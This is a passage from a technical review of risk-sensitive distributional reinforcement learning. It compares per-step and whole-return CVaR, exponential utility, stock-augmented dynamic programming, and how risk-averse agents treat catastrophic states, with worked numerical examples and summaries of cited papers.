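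The same thing happens with less contrived risks. Lim and Malik also tested a chain of three decisions with γ = 0.9. Each decision is a choice between two normally distributed rewards, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. At α = 0.75, the steadier reward is better for a single decision, with a CVaR of 0.63 against 0.58. Over all three decisions, always choosing the more variable reward is better, at 2.04 against 1.90, because good and bad draws partly cancel. Exact per-step calculation, however, selects the steadier reward all three times.

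### Which objectives can an agent optimise step by step?

Dynamic programming finds a policy by working backwards from the last step. At each step, the planner computes the distribution of the remaining return for every state and action, then keeps the distribution of the highest-scoring action in each state. Marthe and colleagues asked which scores always lead to the best policy for the whole return, assuming a fixed number of steps, no discounting and exactly stored distributions. Among scores that vary continuously with the distribution, only the mean and exponential utility always do.

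The proof uses two properties that the score must have. The first is the independence axiom. A state's return distribution is a mixture of the distributions of the possible next states, so a better choice in one next state must never make the mixture worse. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous score that satisfies independence ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, which already rules out CVaR.

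The score must also give the same ranking after the planner adds a constant to every return, because the best action can't depend on rewards that the planner ignores. For an expected utility, this requires

U(z + c) = A(c) U(z) + B(c),

where A and B depend only on c. Differentiating with respect to z gives U′(z + c) = A(c) U′(z). The slope of U therefore changes by the same factor over every interval of length c, wherever the interval starts. Only a constant or exponential slope does this, so U is linear or exponential. Logarithmic utility satisfies independence but fails here.

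Learning full distributions therefore does not enlarge the set of objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly. Older methods could already handle both the mean and exponential utility. Ávila Pires and colleagues work around this limit by adding a running record of past rewards to the state. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every problem, so the per-step rule may still find the best CVaR policy in a particular one. A learned distribution also remains useful for estimating the CVaR of a policy the agent has already chosen.

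Researchers in mathematical finance had reached a similar result. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) reports that, under a mild technical condition, the certainty equivalent of exponential utility is the only convex risk measure that is time-consistent and depends only on the distribution of the final outcome. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) credits the theorem to Kupper and Schachermayer. Moghimi and Ku point out that the mean and the worst case fit this pattern because they are the two extremes of exponential utility.

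### The Bellman equation for exponential utility

Without discounting, the certainty equivalent of exponential utility obeys

Q(x, b) = −(1/a) log E[ exp( −a ( R + max Q(X′, b′) ) ) ],

with the maximum again over the next actions. This works because exponential utility has the delta property, so the agent can ignore past rewards. The expectation of exp(−aZ) over everything that follows is also an average of the expectations from each next state, and lowering any of them lowers the total. (Lower is better here, because the utility has a minus sign.) Static and dynamic risk are therefore the same thing for this measure.

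In the example with two gambles, an agent with a = 0.1 values one gamble at 13.0 and two at 26.0, so it gambles both times. If a is above about 0.46, it accepts the sure −5 both times. In each case, the step-by-step calculation finds the best policy for the total.

Discounting breaks this simple recursion, because the effective risk parameter shrinks from a to γa at the next step. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, make the parameter part of the value function. In the notation used here, their equation is

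Q(x, b; a) = −(1/a) log E[ exp( −a ( R + γ max Q(X′, b′; γa) ) ) ].

The agent now needs values for a, γa, γ²a and so on. Its best action in a state can still change with time, but Bäuerle and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops changing after a finite number of steps. If a is small enough, a fixed policy is optimal from the start. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, show that a broader class of smooth utilities also approaches risk neutrality over long horizons, including under other forms of discounting.

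An alternative is to hold the risk parameter *a* fixed at every step, which makes the objective a form of dynamic risk. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this guarantees an optimal policy that doesn't change with time. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, give Q-learning algorithms for this recursive criterion and an example of the caution it produces. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky one gives a reward of 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of trapping the agent in a state where the reward is −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral agent chooses the risky action. Under the recursive criterion with *a* = 1/9, the risky action is worth −47.6, so the agent always chooses the safe one.

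If the designer instead applied exponential utility once, to the whole discounted return, the agent would also play safe at first but would start taking the risk after about forty steps.

### A CVaR decomposition that overestimates

Adjusting α along the way, as in Gagne and Dayan's example, seems to offer a route to static CVaR. For a fixed policy, the overall CVaR breaks down exactly into CVaRs from the next states, each with its own α. CVaR is the lowest average return that an opponent could force by shifting probability towards the bad next states, within a limit set by the current α. The new α for each next state depends on how much probability the opponent puts there.

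In 2015, Chow and colleagues turned this decomposition into a planning method by letting the agent choose the best action separately for each state and level. Many later papers used this method. In *On Dynamic Program Decompositions of Static Risk Measures* (2023), Hau, Delage and colleagues showed that the method can overestimate the best achievable CVaR, no matter how finely the planner divides the levels.

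In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state always pays 10. In the other, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of outcomes is all 0s, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50s with probability 0.2 and 10s with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

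The error comes from reversing the order of moves. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent then shifts the probabilities against it, whereas in the planning method the opponent moves first and the agent picks its action in response. If the opponent puts little weight on the state with the choice, the agent takes the sure 0, and if the opponent puts a lot of weight there, the agent gambles. A real policy can't do both, because it is fixed before the opponent moves. Against an agent that can respond, the opponent does best with a weight of 0.6, where both actions give 4.

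Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failures to this kind of conflict between the actions that different risk levels require. They constructed a problem in which no single policy based on the state and current risk level is optimal for every starting α. They recommended training a separate policy for each target level. The flaw does not affect methods that track past rewards instead of risk levels.

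### The case for the per-step rule

The main argument for the per-step rule is that it is easy to implement and takes less computation. Zhou and colleagues criticise the rule but acknowledge that adding it to a distributional algorithm requires only a few modifications. The agent also needs no record of past rewards, and Marthe and colleagues say that methods that add one need much more computation in practice. Moghimi and Ku report that most work on risk-sensitive learning from recorded data still applies its risk measure at every step.

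The rule can also be useful for reasons largely unrelated to its stated objective. Marthe and colleagues cite experiments in which agents that chose actions by the distorted mean of their returns learned faster or earned higher average returns, perhaps because they explored differently. These results support using the rule as a training technique, but a designer who wants a particular CVaR can't rely on them.

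Ignoring past rewards can also be an advantage. In the example with two gambles, if an agent wins 100 on the first, its total is already outside the worst tenth of outcomes. The CVaR of the whole return is 79 whether it then gambles or gives up 5, as long as it would gamble after a loss. Static CVaR therefore gives an agent that has done well no reason to be careful, or even to avoid waste. A per-step agent treats future risk the same way however well it has done, which some designers may want in a vehicle or a robot. But weighting risk at every step doesn't guarantee a better worst case. In Lim and Malik's problem with the two-stage lottery, the per-step agent passes up a sure 0.01 for a lottery that can pay nothing.

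Lim and Malik got mixed results from agents trained with the rule. In a test on when to exercise stock options, the per-step agent did worse than Lim and Malik's corrected method, most clearly at low CVaR levels, where a risk-neutral agent did badly. In the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25, the per-step agents' returns varied less than risk-neutral agents' returns, but their mean and CVaR were lower. That comparison covered three training runs of 30 million steps each, and Lim and Malik caution that longer training might change the outcome.

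## How can an agent optimise the risk of its whole return?

The per-step rule goes wrong because it ignores the rewards the agent has already received. The usual fix is to add a running record of those rewards, called the stock, to the state. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected utility of past and future rewards together.

An agent with the utility function log(25 + z), for example, takes the safe route on its first trip but takes the shortcut after collecting 75, because its reserve has grown from 25 to 100. An agent that sees only the roads can't make this switch, because it doesn't know how much it has collected.

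### Keeping the record in the right units

Under discounting, the agent has to rescale its record at every step, because a later reward adds less to the total. After a reward r, the stock changes from c to

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent needs a discounted return of 8, so it starts with a stock of −8. A first reward of 1 changes the stock to −7/0.9, or about −7.78. The return from the next step onward then has to reach about 7.78, since 1 + 0.9 × 7.78 ≈ 8. At any step t, γᵗ times the sum of the stock and the remaining return equals the initial stock plus the whole return.

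Ávila Pires and colleagues credit the method to Bäuerle and Ott, who used it in 2011 to maximise CVaR. They add that Kreps had outlined a similar record for undiscounted problems in 1977. In 2014, Bäuerle and Rieder extended the approach to continuous, increasing utility functions by tracking both the discounted sum of past rewards and the current discount factor γᵗ. The discount factor determines how much future rewards can still change the return, and an agent maximising exponential utility needs to track it when rewards are discounted.

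### The two gambles again

In the example with two gambles, the agent twice chooses between a sure −5 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the best plan is to gamble both times, but an agent that follows the per-step rule does not choose this plan.

CVaR is the highest value, over all thresholds s, of s minus the expected shortfall below s divided by α. For a given threshold, the agent should therefore start with a stock of −s and keep the expected shortfall as small as possible. The 0.1-quantile of the total from gambling twice is 90, so let s be 90. If the agent gambles first, it faces one of two situations at the second decision:

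| First gamble | Stock | Expected shortfall if it gambles again | Expected shortfall if it accepts −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost 10 | −100 | 11 | 105 |
| Won 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

After a loss, the agent needs 100 more. The second gamble gives it exactly 100 nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it 110 short, so the shortfall averages 11. After a win, the agent is indifferent because its total can't fall below 90 whatever it does.

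At the start, gambling has an expected shortfall of 0.1 × 11 = 1.1. If the agent accepted −5 first, it would then need 95, and its lowest possible expected shortfall would be 10.5. It therefore gambles, which gives a CVaR of 90 − 1.1/0.1 = 79.

### Ahead of the threshold and behind it

After the loss, the total cannot exceed 90. The expected shortfall is then 100 minus the mean of the second reward, so minimising it means maximising that mean. A static CVaR agent is therefore risk-neutral whenever it is sure to finish at or below its threshold, however bad the worst remaining outcome is.

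Suppose the second gamble could lose 500 instead of 10. The best threshold is still 90. After a win, the agent refuses the gamble, because losing 500 would take it far below 90. After a loss, when it is already doing badly, it takes the larger risk, because the gamble's expected shortfall below 90 is 60, compared with 105 for the sure −5.

An agent with a static risk measure can become more cautious after good luck, as Moghimi and Ku write, but it can also take more risk after collecting large rewards, as Lim and Malik write. An agent slightly above its threshold has a reason to avoid a gamble that could take it below. If the first win had been 1,000, even losing 500 in the gamble would leave the total above 90, so the agent would no longer have that reason to avoid it.

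An agent that is indifferent between returns above the threshold can end up with a much lower mean return. In the original example, every threshold from 90 to 95 gives the same CVaR of 79, but with a threshold above 90 the agent accepts −5 after a win, and its mean total is 93.4 instead of 178. Giving the mean a small weight in the objective would break the tie in favour of the gamble.

### Finding the threshold

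The agent doesn't know the best threshold in advance. For the two gambles, the candidates look like this:

| Threshold s | Best plan | Expected shortfall | s − shortfall/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Accept −5 twice | 0 | −10 |
| −9 | Gamble twice | 0.11 | −10.1 |
| 0 | Gamble twice | 0.2 | −2 |
| 90 | Gamble twice | 1.1 | 79 |
| 100 | Gamble twice | 3 | 70 |

One way to search is to find the best policy for a threshold, move the threshold to the α-quantile of that policy's return, and repeat. Lim and Malik attribute this procedure to Bäuerle and Ott. It can get stuck. If the agent's initial policy accepts −5 twice, the α-quantile of its return is −10. That policy has zero shortfall at a threshold of −10, so it is already optimal for that threshold and the procedure stops, with a CVaR 89 below the best.

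The agent can avoid the trap by trying many thresholds. This takes little extra computation once it has learned what to do for every stock, because each threshold is a different starting stock for the same policy. But errors in estimating the expected shortfall affect the CVaR estimate more when α is small. At α = 0.1, an error of 1 changes the estimated CVaR by 10.

### Distributional dynamic programming with a stock

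Ávila Pires and colleagues combined the stock with learned return distributions. Their planning method stores a return distribution for every pair of state and stock. For each action, it builds the distribution of the next reward plus γ times the return stored for the next state and stock. It then adds the current stock to every possible return, scores the resulting distribution, and keeps the return distribution of the highest-scoring action.

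The score has to meet two conditions. First, if one set of distributions scores at least as high as another for every state and stock, it must still do so when the state and stock are random. Every expected utility meets this condition, but CVaR doesn't, so the method has to work with the shortfall below a threshold. Second, multiplying every total by γ must never reverse a ranking. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if a score violates either condition, there is a problem in which choosing the best-scoring action at each step leads to a worse policy, even if the agent starts from optimal distributions.

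A utility function f meets the second condition when, for some constant k and every x,

f(γx) = k f(x) + (1 − k) f(0).

The shortfall function min(x, 0) passes with k = γ. Exponential utility fails, so under discounting the stock alone is not enough for it.

When the number of steps has no limit, the guarantee needs a third condition, that the score is Lipschitz. This means that the scores of two distributions differ by at most a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between them. An expected utility is Lipschitz if the slope of f is bounded. The gap between the method's result and the best possible score then has an upper bound that shrinks by a factor of γ with each sweep through the states. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce the bound about a hundredfold.

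In the table below, x is the total return minus a target, and "guaranteed" means the method finds an optimal policy or one whose score is as close to the best as the designer wants.

| Utility | Limited steps, no discounting | Limited steps, discounting | Unlimited steps, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall: min(x, 0) | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Distance from the target: −\|x\| | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
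| Squared distance: −x² | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Unknown |
| Beating the target: 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Can fail |
| Exponential: −exp(−ax) | Guaranteed | Can fail | Can fail |

With limited steps and no discounting, the stock thus extends dynamic programming from the mean and exponential utility to every expected utility.

The failure in the fourth row is a form of procrastination. Suppose that at each step an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and get nothing for that step. Each wait shrinks the discounted reward but leaves it above zero. If the agent's objective depends only on whether its return is positive, collecting now and collecting one step later are equally good. An agent that always resolves this tie by waiting never collects the reward.

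With limited steps and no discounting, the method can also optimise some scores that are not expected utilities. One example is a score of 1 if a negative return is impossible and 0 if there is any chance of one, however small. With unlimited steps, however, every Lipschitz score that meets the first condition is an expected utility. It remains open whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary, whether an optimal return distribution always exists, and how to extend the theory to problems with explicit constraints.

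### An agent that aims for a requested return

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network agent called Deep η-Networks (DηN) on QR-DQN. An extra layer takes the stock c as input, and the network adds the layer's output to the features it extracts from the image. For each action, the agent averages f(c + θᵢ) over the learned quantiles θᵢ, and it picks the action with the highest average. It uses this rule both to act and to compute its training targets.

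In the first tests, the agent had to hit a requested return, with f(x) = −|x|. One was a four-by-four grid with a cell that paid 2 and another that cost 1. The other was the Atari game Pong, in which the agent sometimes had to let its opponent score. The discount factor was 0.997 in both. These are the average returns over 30 training runs on the grid and 12 in Pong:

| Requested return | Grid | Pong |
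|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.95 | not tested |
| 4 | not tested | 2.26 |
| 2 | not tested | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| 0 | not tested | −0.23 |
| −2 | −1.85 | −2.06 |
| −4 | −3.96 | −3.97 |
| −8 | −7.87 | not tested |

In Pong, the average miss was between 0.14 and 0.29 for every requested return except 4, where it was 1.74. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few games from which the agent could learn to score that high. On another grid, with γ = 0.5 and a single reward of 2, the agent learned to wait until discounting had reduced the reward to the requested amount.

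In both settings, the experimenters started each episode with a random stock, because the agent has to know what to do at every stock but visits only a few by itself. In Pong they also rewrote the stocks in recorded games before each update. This is valid because the stock doesn't affect the game, so one recorded move shows what would have happened at any stock. Without this "stock editing", they could not reproduce the Pong results.

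They also cut Pong episodes from thirty minutes to twenty-five seconds. At fifteen actions per second, a point scored after twenty-five seconds adds only about 0.32 to the discounted return, and one scored after a minute adds about 0.07, so later play can hardly change whether the agent meets its target. A late crash would likewise have little effect on any static measure of the discounted return.

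Another grid tested CVaR. The agent could take a safe exit for a reward of 1 or a risky exit for a reward of 3, but the route to the risky exit crossed a cell that gave a reward of −2 half the time. After discounting, the risky route's worse outcome was less than 0.01 below the safe return, while its mean was about 1 higher. An agent maximising CVaR at a small α should still take the safe exit, and DηN usually did. As α rose, the same trained network took the risky exit more often.

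In some episodes the agent reached neither exit and got a return of zero, which is a bad result at any α. Estimation errors could make the expected shortfall look like zero for every action, and the agent then chose at random. While it wandered, dividing by γ made its negative stock more negative, until no available reward could offset it.

In another test, the agent had to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above a limit. With a limit of −6, the best route took three steps, but DηN averaged 4.9. When the experimenters made the penalty for violations ten times as large, the average rose to 6.5, although the best route was still three steps. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the detours to small errors in the return estimates, which the heavy penalty magnified, so an agent can look cautious because of estimation errors.

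### Using fewer distributions

Lim and Malik track the threshold but don't use it as an input to the network. The agent picks its first action by CVaR and sets the threshold s to the α-quantile of that action's return. After each reward r, it updates s to (s − r)/γ, which is the stock with its sign reversed, and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below s. The network still learns one distribution per state and action, as in QR-DQN, so the method requires only a small change to existing code.

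However, a single distribution can't be right for every threshold, because the return after an action depends on what the agent does later, which depends on the threshold. Lim and Malik prove that their agent acts optimally if the best CVaR policy is unique and doesn't depend on past rewards, and if the network already holds that policy's distributions. They don't prove that training reaches those distributions, but it did on simple problems with known solutions, including some in which the best action depended on past rewards. In Asterix, the agent's CVaR at α = 0.25 was better overall than that of the risk-neutral and per-step agents.

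Zhou and colleagues instead give the agent its whole history. In their method, trajectory Q-learning, the network estimates the distribution of the total return, including past rewards, for each sequence of states and actions so far. The agent then applies the risk measure to this distribution. The method works for any distortion function, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with episode length.

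Zhou and colleagues mainly analyse problems in which each action always leads to the same next state. Their histories list states and actions but not rewards, so after the first gamble the agent doesn't know whether it won. It compares possible totals of 200, 90 and −20 from gambling again with 95 and −15 from taking the sure −5, and correctly gambles again. If it knew that it had lost 10, it would compare 90 or −20 with a sure −15. Applying CVaR at α = 0.1 to those totals would make it take the sure −5, as the per-step rule does. When transitions are random, the next state can also reveal whether the agent won. An agent that knows this must also keep the original threshold or adjust α to optimise the risk of its whole return.

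### Several thresholds at once

A spectral risk measure needs several kinks in the utility function, one for each CVaR level, and searching over every combination of their positions soon takes too much computation. QR-SRM, which Moghimi and Ku proposed in *Beyond CVaR*, avoids this search by setting the positions from the learned quantiles. It fixes the utility function, trains a policy for it, moves each kink to the matching quantile of the new policy's return from the start of the episode, and repeats. The state includes the discounted sum of past rewards and the current discount factor.

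Moghimi and Ku prove that, with exact optimisation, the objective never falls from one round to the next. They don't claim that it reaches the best possible value, and it may not. If the objective is CVaR and the starting policy accepts −5 twice, the algorithm would stay in the trap described above. A different random start might avoid it.

In a simulated trading task, QR-SRM trained for CVaR at α = 0.5 scored 0.27 on that measure, while an agent with the per-step rule scored 0.14. At α = 0.2, the per-step agent scored slightly higher than QR-SRM (−0.17 versus −0.21), but its mean was lower.

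Moghimi and Ku also tested the algorithm on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with wind. The agent trained for CVaR at α = 0.2 scored −13.5 on that measure, and one trained for an equal mix of that CVaR and the mean scored −2.9. The difference is only suggestive, because the standard deviations across training runs were 15 and 21. It may arise because CVaR excludes good outcomes. Moghimi and Ku later adapted the approach to actor-critic agents and to learning from recorded data, and proved convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions.

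### Rewarding progress towards the threshold

In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, the agent learns its shortfall only at the end. Every earlier reward is zero, so the agent has little information about which early actions helped. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second problem. Without rewards along the way, each update only multiplies the next state's value by γ. Repeated updates therefore shrink any bounded starting guess to zero, which leaves the agent no way to rank actions. Bäuerle and Ott avoided this by restricting the starting guess to a special class of unbounded functions, but that is hard to enforce in a neural network.

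Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall:

reward = min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0).

With a starting stock of −90, winning 100 on the first gamble earns 90, because the rest of the win lies above the threshold. Losing 10 earns −10. After that loss, winning 100 earns the full 100, so the second gamble earns 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = 89 on average. Gambling twice therefore earns an average of 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 89 = 88.9. Subtracting this from the initial gap of 90 leaves 1.1, the same expected shortfall as before. The agent can now maximise an ordinary average of rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues give a general formula for turning a suitable utility function into such rewards, and for the shortfall function it produces the reward used here.

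Muni and colleagues add a practical learning algorithm. They divide the stock into a grid with spacing Δ and run Q-learning on the enlarged table, with one run covering all values of α. Because the stock doesn't affect the environment, they use each observed transition to update the entries for every stock on the grid. The table converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

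The grid introduces an error. For a planner that rounds stocks down and solves the table exactly, the resulting CVaR is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

below the best possible. With γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and a spacing of 0.01, the limit is 0.9. With γ = 0.99 it is 9.9, so long-term problems need a much finer grid. The proof assumes that no reward is positive, which a designer can arrange by subtracting a constant from every reward.

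The experiments used 5,000 values for the stock and a small map on which a robot had to avoid craters. After 50,000 training iterations, the learned values had converged to those from exact planning. The policies also agreed closely at most levels of α, except between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes.

### Exponential utility without a stock

Past rewards don't affect choices under exponential utility, so Thoppe and colleagues need no stock in their two versions of Q-learning for the recursive criterion. The recursion takes the logarithm of an average, and a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the average but not of its logarithm. To deal with this, one version keeps a second, faster-moving estimate of the average, while the other learns the exponentiated values directly and converts them at the end. They prove that both versions converge.

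They also state that the recursion gives the exponential utility of the whole discounted return, but this is not true in general. Suppose the agent reaches the shortcut one step after the start, with γ = 0.9 and a = 0.1. The recursion gives 0.9 × 3.30 = 2.97. Applying exponential utility once, to the whole discounted return, gives 3.73. (One step of the proof needs Jensen's inequality in the opposite direction.)

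### Guarantees and problem size

The methods with proofs that learning converges from observed transitions are the two that work only with small tables:

| Method | What the agent tracks | Guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DηN, Ávila Pires and colleagues | Stock | For the exact planning method, not the network | Small grids, Pong |
| Threshold tracking, Lim and Malik | Threshold, but not as a network input | Only if the best policy ignores past rewards; convergence open | Option trading, Asterix |
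| Trajectory Q-learning, Zhou and colleagues | All past states and actions | Convergence of exact updates, mainly with predictable transitions | Small grids, continuous control |
| QR-SRM, Moghimi and Ku | Past rewards and discount factor | No round makes the objective worse; may miss the best policy | Trading, Lunar Lander |
| Q-learning with shortfall rewards, Muni and colleagues | Stock on a grid | Convergence, with a known limit on the grid error | Small tables only |
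| Exponential Q-learning, Thoppe and colleagues | Nothing extra | Convergence, for the recursive objective | Worked example; small tables only |

Muni and colleagues expect their reward to work with neural networks, which could take the stock as a continuous input instead of using the grid, but they have not tested this.

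## Why should a risk-averse policy stay away from catastrophic states, and when does it not?

A catastrophic state is one with a very large or irreversible loss, such as a crash, a fall or a ruinous cost. Expecting a risk-averse agent to avoid such states requires four assumptions. The catastrophe must lower the return, and the learned return distribution must include it. The utility function or quantile weighting must give it enough extra weight to change the agent's choice. Finally, a safer action must exist, and the agent must be able to find it during training.

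All of this holds for a well-trained agent that uses CVaR at α = 0.1 to choose between the shortcut and the safe route. In other problems, any of the assumptions can fail, and the failure is often hard to notice because the agent may still be maximising its objective correctly.

### How a distant danger changes an early choice

Suppose a robot can reach a goal by walking along three cells at the edge of a cliff. On each cell it falls with probability 0.01. The walk returns −100 if it ends in a fall and 10 otherwise. The robot can instead go inland, which always returns 6, but it has to decide before it reaches the edge.

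At first, the network may know about falls only from the last cell. The next Bellman update mixes that cell's distribution into the distribution of the cell before it, and so on back to the start:

| Edge cells still to cross | Chance of a fall | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 8.9 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 7.8 | −11.9 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 6.7 | −22.7 |

A risk-neutral agent chooses the edge because its expected return is 6.7, compared with 6 inland. An agent that maximises CVaR goes inland while it is still on safe ground. When catastrophic returns are propagated back to earlier states, the mean falls too, but CVaR falls ten times as fast.

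The stored distribution depends on what the agent will do later. If the robot could always turn inland without slipping, it could walk up to the edge, and the distribution at the start would contain no falls. It needs to keep its distance only because of slips, gusts and other disturbances it can't control. *ACReL* (2021) shows this on a map with lava. As α decreased, the best paths moved further from the lava, and so did the paths learned by an implicit quantile agent and by an agent trained against an adversary. Both agents were slightly too cautious at some levels, including α = 1, where they should have been risk-neutral.

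How far an agent stays from catastrophic states also depends on where it applies the risk measure. Gagne and Dayan compared three agents with α = 0.18 in a grid with a distant lava pit. The agent with static CVaR headed for the goal from every state. The agent that reapplied α to the remaining return quit if bad luck took it into the lower part of the grid. The agent with dynamic CVaR quit at the start.

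### Rare losses of different sizes

CVaR multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most 1/α, however severe the outcome is. Exponential utility weights each outcome with return z by its probability times exp(−az), so the extra weight grows exponentially with the loss. For the ordinary shortcut, the crash gets about half of the total weight under both CVaR at α = 0.1 and exponential utility at a = 0.1.

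They differ enormously when the loss is rare and extreme. Suppose a road normally returns 10 but ends in disaster once in a million trips:

| Return in a disaster | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Exponential utility, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| −200 | 10.00 | 10.00 | −61.9 |
| −1,000 | 10.00 | 9.99 | −861.8 |

If the alternative is a guaranteed return of 8, a risk-neutral agent gives up this road only when the loss from the disaster reaches about 2,000,000. The CVaR agent gives it up at about 200,000, and the agent with exponential utility at 113. So CVaR at an ordinary level offers little protection against a one-in-a-million disaster, while exponential utility can let such a disaster dominate every decision.

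The stronger magnification also makes learning harder. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that regret under exponential utility grows exponentially with both the risk parameter and the episode length.

### Protection against a wrong model

Both rules have a second interpretation, in which the agent maximises its mean return but an opponent can change the probabilities. Let P be the learned distribution and Q the opponent's replacement. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the formula for CVaR:

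CVaR_α(Z) = min E_Q[Z], over all Q with Q(z) ≤ P(z)/α for every outcome z.

The opponent does the most damage by assigning as much probability as the limit allows to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, until the total reaches 1. That leaves only the worst α share of outcomes, whose average is the CVaR.

For exponential utility the opponent has no fixed limit but pays for every change:

−(1/a) log E_P[exp(−aZ)] = min over Q of { E_Q[Z] + (1/a) KL(Q, P) }.

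KL(Q, P) is the relative entropy, the sum of Q(z) log(Q(z)/P(z)) over all outcomes. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q differs more from P. On the shortcut with a = 0.1, the opponent does best by raising the crash probability to 51 per cent. The mean return is then −5.4 and the opponent's penalty is 8.7, and their sum is the certainty equivalent of 3.3.

In a problem with several steps, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that static CVaR gives the opponent one budget for the whole trajectory. The opponent can multiply the probability of each transition, but along any trajectory the product of the multipliers can't exceed 1/α. (This result concerns a fixed policy, so the flaw later found in their planning method doesn't affect it.)

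The budget explains why taking two gambles in a row has a CVaR of 79. At α = 0.1, the opponent can make the first gamble lose for certain, which multiplies its probability of losing by ten and uses up the budget. The second gamble keeps its true odds, so the agent ends with 90 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, an average of 79. Dynamic CVaR would renew the budget at each step, so both gambles would lose for certain.

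The formulas also guarantee a minimum true mean return when the learned distribution is wrong by a limited amount. If no outcome is more than 1/α times as likely in reality as in the learned distribution, the true mean is at least the learned CVaR. In the example, if the learned crash probability is 2 per cent, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 4, and the true mean is at least 4 as long as the real crash probability is no more than 20 per cent. For exponential utility, the true mean is at least the certainty equivalent minus KL/a, where KL measures how far the true distribution is from the learned one.

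These guarantees apply to the mean and include no margin for risk. If the true crash probability is 20 per cent, the worst tenth of trips are all crashes. Rigter makes a similar point about robust planning, which guards against a wrong model but is risk-neutral towards the randomness within each model. An agent that needs protection from both must therefore account for that randomness as well.

Neither opponent can add an outcome that P rules out, because it can only multiply the probabilities P assigns. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, tested a CVaR agent on a driving task where the short route ended in a crash on about 27 per cent of trips. The agent took that route whenever its data contained no crash. A version that considered every crash probability consistent with the data never crashed. Reweighting can't correct the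 size of a loss either. If the network estimates the loss from a crash as 20 when it is really 2,000, the opponent still uses 20.

Some robust methods instead put a fixed limit on the relative entropy. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses the fact that such a limit is equivalent to exponential utility with a risk parameter chosen to fit the limit. The paper also explains that taking the worst of m sampled next states is usually too harsh, because putting all the probability on one of m equally likely states has a relative entropy of log m, which may be far above the limit.

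A limit on relative entropy can still produce extreme caution about rare events. Under entropic value-at-risk at level α, which Grand-Clément defines by limiting relative entropy to −log α, the opponent can raise a one-in-a-million probability to about 20 per cent when α = 0.1. Under CVaR at the same level, the opponent can raise it only to one in 100,000. The right risk measure depends on what kind of error the designer expects, and an error by a factor of 200,000 is plausible only if the original estimate was little more than a guess.

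Experiments give some support to the link between risk aversion and robustness. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking robots with CVaR and then added random noise to their movements. In each of three tasks, a risk-averse policy did better under noise than the risk-neutral one. But the best risk-averse policies also did better without noise, so the advantage may come partly from better training.

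### Harm that the return barely records

Discounting can make a distant catastrophe count for almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 after 500 steps counts as 1,000 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 6.6. An agent would accept that loss, even if certain, for a reward of 7 now. Risk aversion can't help when the loss is certain, and it helps little when the loss is uncertain because the discounted loss is so small. At a = 0.1, exponential utility magnifies a loss of 6.6 by a factor of less than 2, compared with about 10⁴³ for an immediate loss of 1,000.

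An agent that follows the per-step rule discounts from the present moment, so it gives a loss more weight as the loss gets closer. Fifty steps beforehand, the loss counts as 605. This helps if the agent can still avoid the loss, but not if the decision that made it unavoidable came hundreds of steps earlier.

Raising γ to 0.999 would make the original loss count as 606. It would also slow down most planning algorithms, because their running time grows with 1/(1 − γ), which would rise from 100 to 1,000.

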